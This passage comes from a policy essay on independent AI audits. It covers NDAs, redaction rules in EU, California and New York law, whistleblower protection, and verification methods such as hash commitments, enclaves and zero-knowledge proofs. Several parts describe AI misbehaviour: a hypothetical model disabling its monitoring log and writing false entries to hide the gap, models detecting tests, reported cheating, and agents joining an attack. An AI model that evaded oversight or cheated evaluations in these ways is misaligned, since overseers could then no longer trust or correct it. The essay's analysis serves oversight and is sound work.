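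Signatories must also have qualified outsiders test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already passed such an assessment, or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The company attaches any reports from these outsiders to its Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. This limit is odd because the Model Report goes to the AI Office in confidence, yet a strict enough NDA might keep the outsiders' reports from the office as well as from the public.

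The public gets much less. A signatory publishes a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The code doesn't require the signatory to explain each removal.

One clause does limit vetoes. After releasing a model, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with few safeguards. If these evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for publishing what they find. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because the findings would materially increase the risk. The ban on technical retaliation is useful because a company can punish an evaluator by closing her account without going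 to court. But Samwald and colleagues wrote this protection for research after release, and it doesn't clearly cover an auditor who sees an unreleased model under a separate contract.

The Commission has legal powers to back up the code. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 the Act has allowed it to fine companies. But its staff must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may learn that the Commission has acted without learning much about why.

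### California: explain the redaction and keep the original

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, though the law doesn't require any.

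A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

This provides about two-thirds of a redaction statement. The reader learns what kind of material is missing and why, but not whether it matters to the conclusions, and the explanation comes from the company instead of an auditor. The duty to keep the original is still quite valuable, because an investigator could later compare it with the published report to see what the company cut.

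But the rule covers only documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law. An auditor's report is not one of them, so a company can still use its contract to redact or veto the report without giving a reason.

Some information goes to officials but not to the public. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports.

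SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. This may be the most important part of the law for a reviewer bound by a non-disclosure agreement, because it can let her report a developer's misleading summary of her findings as a suspected violation.

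### New York: a law that starts in January

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary of the text before the amendments, lists a yearly independent audit. The developer would have published a summary of it with "appropriate redactions" and sent a copy to the state's homeland security division. That division and the Attorney General could also have seen the company's safety protocol without redactions.

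According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough. The amendments replaced much of the bill with rules modelled on California's. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer in New York will have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, a much weaker requirement than having to give one access every year.

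New York created a new office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, with broad power to write further rules. The department already supervises banks, so it has some experience reading companies' confidential information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

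### Federal bills that would put evaluators inside companies

Congress had three main proposals before it in early December 2026, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
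|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before staff or customers use them |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Companies need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

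The SAFE AI Act would change an auditor's position most, because a government evaluator wouldn't need the company's invitation. Its three sponsors, only one of them a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Beyer says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that they were still seeking advice on the wording. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start after 18 months.

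How much the public would learn from these evaluators depends on what they must publish. Even with a desk at the company, a government evaluator with no duty to report publicly would leave the public knowing roughly what it knows now.

Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a draft bill of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of certain disasters would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. This requirement would cover disasters that involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and that threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury or cause over $1 billion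 in damage.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. He may be right about the power to block a model, but the duty on evaluators is worth keeping whatever happens to the rest of the draft, because it matters when an auditor finds something serious.

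Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX promised the White House they would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Who may break an NDA to warn an official

Suppose an auditor finds a serious danger and the company refuses to disclose it. Federal law offers her some help. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives an individual immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade-secret law if she meets two conditions. She must disclose the secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, and she must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. (The Act also protects sealed filings in court.)

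The Act's immunity extends beyond employees, and companies must mention it in their confidentiality contracts with individual contractors and consultants. A company that leaves out the notice can't claim punitive damages or legal fees from the contractor or consultant in a suit under the Act.

The protection has several gaps. It covers liability under trade-secret law but doesn't mention breach of contract, so a company might sue over the NDA instead. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA that stops someone from reporting a crime, but the auditor can't count on that. The immunity covers an "individual", which probably excludes the nonprofit that employs the auditor and signed the contract. She may also have to prove in court that she qualifies for immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge let a company's claim against an employee who had given its documents to his lawyer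 go ahead, because the court didn't yet have enough facts to decide whether he was immune.

The largest gap comes from the phrase "suspected violation of law", because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a rule. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, and the risks these employees feared were still legal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

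SB 53 fills this gap for some people, whom it calls "covered employees". A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for doing so. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the danger needn't involve illegal conduct. They can also report violations of SB 53 itself.

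A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That describes an outside auditor's work well, but she isn't employed by the company she audits. The definition doesn't specify whose employee the person must be, so her lawyer could argue that it includes her. I don't think this argument would worry a company's lawyers much, since an earlier version of the bill expressly covered contractors and the legislature removed them.

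Other laws protect outsiders better. New York's general whistleblower statute, which is separate from the RAISE Act, counts individual independent contractors as employees and covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A freelance evaluator might qualify, but it is less clear that an auditing firm's employee would. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It frees them from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed they had to do so to reveal a breach of EU law. It can even protect someone who goes to the press if the danger to the public is imminent. But it is unclear how much the directive would help an American auditor with an American contract.

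### One finding and the people who might hear it

Priya works for a nonprofit auditor in California. Under an NDA, she reads a large developer's records of how its staff use an unreleased model. She finds that the model has several times switched off the log that monitors it and written false entries to cover the gap. The developer stated in its published risk report that its models have shown no sign of evading monitoring. She asks the developer to correct the report, and it refuses.

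The table compares her position with that of an employee on the company's own safety team who finds the same thing.

| Who hears about it | The company's employee | Priya |
|---|---|---|
| The company's leadership | Protected | Normally allowed, since the information is the company's own |
| California's Attorney General, about the misleading report | Protected | Probably immune under trade-secret law; unclear under the contract |
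| The Attorney General, about a danger that breaks no law | Protected if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic | Probably a breach |
| The EU's AI Office | Unclear | Unclear |
| Another auditor or a journalist | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |

Priya has two suspected violations to take to the Attorney General. The company's statement looks misleading, and the false log entries may be a critical safety incident that the company had to report within 15 days. If the model had written false entries only in a test she designed to provoke it, and the company had published nothing on the subject, she might have none, and her legal protection would be much weaker even though the model would be just as dangerous.

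She should see a lawyer first. The trade-secret immunity covers that conversation if its purpose is to report the suspected violations. She should give the Attorney General only what he needs to understand the suspected violations. Handing over the model's training recipe too would make it harder to show that reporting was her sole purpose.

In practice the company might not sue, because a lawsuit against someone who warned the authorities would attract the attention it wanted to avoid. It could instead stop inviting her employer to do audits, and none of the American protections clearly gives an outside auditor a right to the next contract.

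A legal duty to report would help Priya more than a right to report. OpenAI's published contract terms let an assessor disclose what a law requires, so under similar terms a compulsory report wouldn't breach the agreement. The company would also have less reason to blame her, since any auditor would have had to do the same. The 72-hour rule in Anthropic's draft has these advantages, but its threshold is high. Priya might struggle to argue that false log entries, though alarming, are an imminent risk to more than 50 people.

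### When the regulator says nothing

Reporting a finding to a regulator helps the public only if the regulator acts on it. Bank supervision, a popular model for AI oversight, is a discouraging example. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes examiners inside AI companies like those who oversee large financial institutions. Silicon Valley Bank had such examiners, and when it failed in March 2023 it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors didn't know because the findings were confidential. The Federal Reserve published the number only after the collapse.

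The examiners' findings were kept secret because announcing that a bank is in trouble can cause a run on it. An AI regulator could similarly argue that announcing an unfixed flaw would invite attacks. But the examiners had seen many of the problems and still hadn't got the bank to fix them in time, and nobody outside could press the examiners to act faster.

Government AI testers have published more than bank examiners do, though not consistently. In May 2024 the British AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute was then called, reported that simple tricks could defeat the safeguards of all the models it had tested. It identified the models only by colours, so readers couldn't tell which companies had made them. That November it and its American counterpart published a joint report on a named model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In September 2025 the American body, by then called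 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a harsh assessment of models from China's DeepSeek. Anyone could download those models, so CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to test them and risked less by criticising them.

Staffing is a more immediate problem. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) puts CAISI's appropriation at $15 million and proposes $100 million a year. Five of the most thorough company audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could use up the current budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for pre-release reviews binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

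A government tester may be more independent than a private auditor because it doesn't need the company's money or its permission to come back. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies chose. A government evaluator would avoid that problem. But officials have other reasons to keep quiet. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, ministers may want a national champion to succeed, and an examiner may hope to work for the company one day.

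A private auditor may fear losing access, while an official may fear embarrassing a minister. Because these pressures differ, a company would find it harder to hide a bad result if both saw the same evidence and published a conclusion than if only one did. This works only if the official has to publish something, as Huawei's overseers did every year.

California has a modest version of this. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised, combined yearly report on what covered employees have disclosed. Readers might learn, for example, that four people warned of a serious danger, but not which company they worked for.

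## Checking an auditor's result without seeing the secret evidence

When a regulator reads an auditor's full report, the public still has to trust the regulator. Some methods from cryptography and chip design let people check certain facts about secret material for themselves. These methods work on things a computer can process exactly, such as a text, a model or a test score, and are little help with an auditor's opinions.

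### A fingerprint of the full report

The method that takes the least work is a cryptographic commitment. The auditor runs her finished report through a hash function, a public formula that turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. She publishes the fingerprint and keeps the report secret. If a court or regulator later obtains the report, they can run it through the same formula and check whether the result matches the published fingerprint.

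A toy formula multiplies each letter's number (a = 1 to z = 26) by its position in the word and adds the results. "Fail" gives 6×1 + 1×2 + 9×3 + 12×4 = 83, and "pass" gives 151. An auditor whose secret report is the single word "fail" publishes 83. If the company later shows a judge a report that reads "pass", the judge gets 151 and knows the report is not the original.

The toy hash function is easy to cheat because "met" also gives 83. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce a number 256 binary digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same number.

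Another weakness is that outsiders can guess a short report. If they suspect that it reads "Our tester got past the safeguards in *n* of 40 attempts", they can compute the fingerprint for all 41 values of *n* and see which one matches. To prevent this, the auditor adds a long random string to the text before she computes the fingerprint, and reveals the string only to someone entitled to read the report.

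She can also compute a separate fingerprint for each paragraph. If the company then redacts paragraph 12, readers can check that the others are unchanged and that exactly one is missing.

The best time to publish the fingerprint is before the company reads the draft. A regulator who obtains the original draft can then see what changed during the company's review, and the public will know that a report exists even if the company blocks its publication. But the auditor may need the company's permission to publish the fingerprint. OpenAI's published terms, for example, treat an assessor's own work product as confidential, and a cautious lawyer might apply that even to a fingerprint that looks like a meaningless number.

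A commitment shows that a text existed by a certain date, but the text may still be wrong. An auditor could also commit to both a harsh version and a mild one, then produce whichever suits her, so each review should have only one fingerprint in a public log. Someone also needs the power to demand the original. California already makes large developers keep unredacted originals of their own safety documents for five years. If they also had to publish fingerprints of those originals, an investigator could check that nobody had edited them since.

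### A test on a computer that neither side can look into

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. In remote attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into the enclave at startup and signs the fingerprint with a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone can then check the signature against the chip maker's certificates.

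Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to run an auditor's secret test on a company's secret model:

1. The enclave starts from public software and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs a statement that the key belongs to an enclave running that software.
2. The company checks the signature and sends its model, encrypted so that only the enclave can open it. The auditor sends her questions and grading program in the same way.
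3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the grading program to the score. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

The fourth step could help readers more than the encryption does. Because the enclave publishes the score automatically, the company can't read it first and then block it. The company can still refuse to take part, but it has to decide before it knows the result.

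If the company runs its chatbot in an enclave, customers could later use the enclave to confirm that the chatbot is using the model with the published fingerprint. Huawei's inspectors had no similarly easy way to check whether the equipment contained the code they had read.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. It produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the ratio its prices give for the same kind of processor without an enclave.

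They also had to compress the model to fit in memory. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the fuller version on the GPU. An enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two behave alike.

### Google's double-blind test

Newer enclaves include GPUs, which removes most of the overhead. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such test of a large company's private model. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage co-founded, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, on questions that no model had processed before. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. A 2024 trial by Anthropic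 and Britain's AI Safety Institute used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, but they take the figure from NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, and report no measurement of their own. They found that legal agreements and code review were now the main burden.

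Code review is difficult because each side may have secrets in its programs as well as in its data. The design lets a company black out parts of its code if a checking program confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The auditor can then approve those parts without reading them. But rewriting Gemini's software to fit the list was too much work for the pilot, so AVERI knowingly accepted that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted".

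A larger weakness of the pilot was that AVERI had to trust Google for part of the assurance that Google could not read AVERI's questions. Enclaves are supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break them. But Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The claim in the technical paper is more qualified, though half of the paper's authors list Google as an affiliation.

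Keeping the questions secret is still useful. With an enclave, Epoch AI could have tested OpenAI's model on FrontierMath without giving the company the problems.

However, the public never learned how Gemini did. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score. In this design, the two sides agree beforehand who receives the result, and they can exclude the public. The technology meant that Google and AVERI needed to trust each other a little less, but it gave readers no way to check the model's safety.

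### Larger models and broken enclaves

An auditor may also want to inspect a model's internal activity while it runs. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried this in an enclave with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, spread over eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave made the work 33 per cent slower when a tool copied out the internal activity, and about 7 per cent slower without the tool. They work for the company that supplied the enclaves, so they have an interest in the result, but they explain the slowdown. Encryption slows the traffic between the main processor and the GPUs, and the tool creates much more of that traffic.

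The slowdown would be tolerable for an audit. Security flaws are more worrying, because researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, for instance by giving the chip false information about where data sits in memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which maker's signature to trust. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak the model or the questions.

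A chip that works correctly can also sign a misleading statement if its fingerprint leaves something out. Trail of Bits examined the enclaves that WhatsApp uses for AI features and advised developers never to trust data that the chip has not measured (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). For example, if the fingerprint covers a model's weights but not its standing instructions, the company could add "refuse every request" to those instructions on the day of the test, and the signature would still be valid.

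### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, thinks they are identical. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and would be right only half the time. Her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. So 20 correct answers in a row should convince Ben that the balls are different, though he still won't know which one is red.

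The company first publishes a commitment to its language model's weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes how the auditor then sends an input, receives an output with a proof, and checks the proof against the commitment. She never sees the weights and doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

These proofs also rely on random checks. The company's software turns the claim "every step of this calculation was correct" into a claim that certain polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 or less agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the auditor checks one point chosen at random from a billion, her chance of missing a difference is at most one in a million. Real systems choose from far more points, and add random numbers so that the values she sees reveal nothing about the weights.

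Making a proof takes much longer than generating the answer, but proof systems have improved quickly. A 2024 system called zkLLM could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters. It needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Anthropic's FlashProve can now prove a run of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives FlashProve's speed as about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. By default, though, each proof covers only the next token after a passage of text, not a whole reply.

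Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for 500 test answers would cost $32, which an auditor could easily afford. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. For now, Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

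Both systems also require a modified version of the model. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware, so a proof needs an exact version that uses whole numbers. Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. A company could serve the whole-number version to its customers, but if it doesn't, the proof is about a slightly different model from the one they use.

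In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving things about the model as it normally runs. The proof checks random samples of the calculation and allows for rounding. With the default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Reducing that to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. Song designed the system to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and says it may miss small changes to the output. This is a serious gap for a safety audit, because a company that wanted to look safe might need to change only the few words that turn help into a refusal.

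Auditors often care more about how a company trained its model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends zero-knowledge proofs to training, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its reported times are estimates, calculated by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding them up, not by timing a complete training run.

### Claims that a computer cannot check

Suppose an auditor tests a model in an enclave and makes the six claims below.

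| Claim | Could a signature or proof support it? |
|---|---|
| We tested the model with this fingerprint | Yes |
| It gave harmful answers to 12 of 500 questions | Yes, if a program graded them |
| Customers use the same model | Only if the company's servers prove it for their replies |
| The questions cover the likely kinds of misuse | No |
| The company has no more dangerous model in-house | No |
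| The company's safeguards are inadequate | No |

AVERI's own staff graded Gemini's answers, so a signature could have shown which answers the model gave but not that the grades were fair.

A proof also can't show that the test was a good one. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, the proof of its good behaviour is still valid. Secret questions make this problem harder to notice, because other experts can't examine them. The auditor can partly fix that by publishing the questions once she has stopped using them. The signed result contains their fingerprint, so anyone can then confirm that she used those questions.

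Withheld facts are a harder problem, because a proof covers only the data entered. In Anthropic's staff survey, for example, one of the 16 employees never answered the crucial question. If the company had entered that person as a "no", an enclave would have signed a wrong total even though it counted the entries correctly.

Some of the assurances that auditors rely on can't be turned into calculations. For example, OpenAI stated that it knew of no evidence against METR's main results on GPT-5, and no program can search what a company's staff know. Two experts who agree that a model gave 12 harmful answers out of 500 may also disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate, because that depends on what the answers would help someone do.

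## What redactions, softened wording and vetoes do to a report

A computer can prove which model an auditor tested, but not that her verdict is fair. Readers have only her published text to judge the verdict by, and the company may have influenced that text. How much this matters depends on whether the company could redact, soften or veto what she wrote, and on what readers know about the review from other sources.

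### The cases side by side

| Case | Who sees all the evidence | Whom the reviewer serves | Who can cut, edit or block | Is the review's existence public? | Has bad news appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Progressive* case, 1979 | The judge and the government | The magazine and Morland | The government cuts court papers, under the judge's order | Yes | Yes: a weapons physicist swore that the government's expert was wrong |
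| British closed hearings | The judge, the government and the special advocate | The excluded person | The government objects, and the judge decides | Usually | Yes, though some of it only in closed judgments |
| Huawei's source code | The centre and GCHQ, but the full code only from 2017 | The government and the network operators | The oversight board, where GCHQ had the final say | Yes, with a yearly report | Yes: "serious and systematic defects" |
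| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI | The public, without a formal duty | OpenAI, which had to approve the text | Yes, once METR published | Yes: frequent cheating |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | OpenAI | The public, without a formal duty | OpenAI could cut non-public facts and suggest edits | Yes, once they published | Yes: about 700 agents joined the attack |
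| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, March 2026 | Anthropic | The public and Anthropic | Anthropic could cut or veto | Yes, throughout | Yes: METR doubted one of four main claims |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic | The public and Anthropic | Anthropic could cut but not veto | Yes: Anthropic announced METR's access in October | Yes: the models may have crossed a warning threshold |
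| AVERI on Google's Gemini, 2026 | Nobody, by design | Google, which got the report | Google and AVERI agree who gets the result | Yes | No: nobody published a safety score |

Almost every row of the table includes bad news, so a secrecy agreement doesn't always keep criticism out of a report. But the table is biased because it can't include reviews that companies vetoed before anyone heard of them. The companies could also tolerate the bad news about AI. None of those reviewers concluded that a company should stop using a model.

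### A lawyer with a judge, an auditor without one

The lawyers in the *Progressive* case could not discuss the secret evidence with Morland, but they could discuss all of it with the judge, who had the sealed papers. If the lawyers told him that a government affidavit was weak, he didn't need to trust them because he could read it himself.

An AI auditor's readers usually can't check her findings themselves. If she writes that a company's safeguards are adequate, and the evidence is secret, they have to rely on her competence and honesty. Unlike a lawyer, who can be openly partisan and still be useful to a judge, a partisan auditor is not much use to the public.

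The lawyers also had an obvious client, and their opponents controlled the secrets. An auditor's client may be the company or the public. Suppose she tells the company about a flaw in a confidential memo, and the company fixes it. She has done her job if she works for the company, but not if she works for the public, which still doesn't know how the company behaves when nobody is checking. Many AI reviews are meant to serve both, and when their interests conflict, the contract usually favours the company.

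The government had to persuade a court to stop the article, and the judge heard from both parties before issuing even the first, temporary order, as Warren recorded. The magazine also appealed. By contrast, a company with a contractual veto doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the auditor has nobody to appeal to.

An auditor with access to a model has one advantage over the lawyers, because she can run her own tests on it, while they had to work with the evidence the government chose to file. A judge who reads everything can still be wrong, as Warren was about what was already public. Either the AI Office in Brussels or the arbitrator that Brundage and colleagues propose could do part of a judge's job, but only if it hears the auditor's objections as well as the company's account.

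### What a clean report is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious problem. An auditor who examines one of the 200 finds the problem 80 per cent of the time, and she never raises a false alarm. If she examines all 1,000 and reports honestly, she publishes 160 reports of a problem and 840 clean reports. Of the clean reports, 40 are about systems whose problem she missed. Someone who reads a clean report should put the chance of a serious problem at 40 in 840, or 4.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before the audit.

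Now suppose every company has a veto and uses it on every bad report. The 160 bad reports disappear, but the 840 clean ones are still published word for word, so the risk after a clean report is still 4.8 per cent. The veto doesn't make a clean report less informative, because a bad audit would have ended in silence instead.

When a company can veto a report, the absence of a report can itself be informative. If everyone knows that the auditor examined all 1,000 systems, they can tell that any system without a report is one of the 160, even though the company blocked the report.

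Secret audits protect the company much better, because outsiders can't tell a blocked report from an audit that never happened. Suppose auditors examine only half of the systems, chosen at random, and nobody outside knows which half. The public sees 420 clean reports and no report on the other 580 systems. Of those, 500 were never audited, and 100 of the 500 have the problem. The remaining 80 had a bad report that the company blocked. So 180 of the 580 systems without a published report have the problem, and the lack of a report raises the risk only from 20 to 31 per cent.

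Readers can infer less from silence when audits are rarer. Silence implies a risk of 51 per cent if auditors secretly examine eight systems in ten, but only 21 per cent if they examine one in ten, which is close to what readers would estimate with no information.

Editorial control does more damage to clean reports. Suppose auditors again examine all 1,000 systems and companies can't block anything, but they get half of the 160 bad findings reworded to sound clean. There are now 920 clean-sounding reports, and 120 of them are about systems with the problem. The risk after a clean report is 13 per cent, nearly three times what it would be without the rewording. This also hurts companies whose systems are sound, because readers can't tell their honest reports from the reworded ones. If companies reword only one bad finding in ten, the risk is 6.5 per cent. If they reword all of them, it is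 20 per cent, the same as with no audit.

These figures come from the formula p(1 − D) / (1 − pD), which gives the risk that a system has the problem after a clean report. Here p is the share of systems that have the problem, and D is the share of problems that the auditor both finds and reports in words readers recognise as bad. For the honest auditor, D is 0.8. Rewording half of her bad findings cuts D to 0.4, so a clean report then leaves the same risk as one from an honest auditor who misses 60 per cent of problems.

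Poor access also lowers D. If an honest auditor sees so little that she finds only 20 per cent of problems, the risk remaining after a clean report is 16.7 per cent. This is higher than the risk with a good auditor when companies rewrite half of her unfavourable findings. A company that wants a reassuring report may therefore do better to limit what the auditor sees than to dispute her wording.

### Why silence doesn't always give a company away

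Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, gave the basic argument for why a company would volunteer bad news. Suppose three companies have audit scores of 90, 60 and 30, and customers know the three scores but not which company has which. If all three keep quiet, customers assume each has the average score, 60. The company with 90 would rather prove its score, so it publishes. The two silent companies now average 45, so the one with 60 publishes too. Customers can then work out that the last company's score is 30. Economists call this unraveling.

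*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) states that unraveling requires disclosure to cost nothing and the audience to know that the company has the information. An audit that everyone knows about meets the second condition, which is why blocking the report in the example revealed what the company wanted to hide.

In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped the condition that outsiders know whether a company has a result to disclose. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, only half of companies have had an audit, and a company without one can't prove it. Of 1,000 companies, the 500 without an audit have systems that would score 50 on average. If every audited company with a score below 41.4 also keeps quiet, that adds 207 companies, with an average of 20.7. The average for all 707 silent companies is then 41.4. A company with a score of 42 therefore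 gains by publishing, and one with 41 gains by keeping quiet. Even a company that scored 5 is treated as if it had scored 41.4. If nine companies in ten have had an audit, the cut-off falls to 24.

The same thing can happen inside a single report if readers don't know how much evidence there was. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of an investment fund that trades privately before it opens to the public. Investors don't know how long it did so, so the fund can drop its early bad months and present a shorter record.

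An AI company could do this by choosing the dates an investigation covers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led up to the attack had begun in May. But OpenAI had disclosed the earlier activity itself, and METR printed the dates at the top of its report and listed what was out of scope. Unlike the fund's investors, readers could therefore see that the record was incomplete.

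Marking a redaction similarly shows readers that the company has information it isn't sharing, which Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires them to know. If a cut is unmarked, readers don't know whether there was anything to share, as in the case Dye described. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's report, METR confirmed that every redaction was marked where it occurred, partly to assure readers that the redactions didn't affect the rest of the text.

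Companies may not disclose everything even when readers know that the evidence exists and that the company could prove what it shows. Publishing can harm a company, for example by giving away a trade secret. A company whose result is only slightly better than readers would otherwise assume may therefore decide not to publish. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models a case in which information goes out of date. In that model, any cost of certification is enough to prevent full disclosure, and the companies with stale information keep quiet. A reader who finds no date on an AI audit should probably assume it is old.

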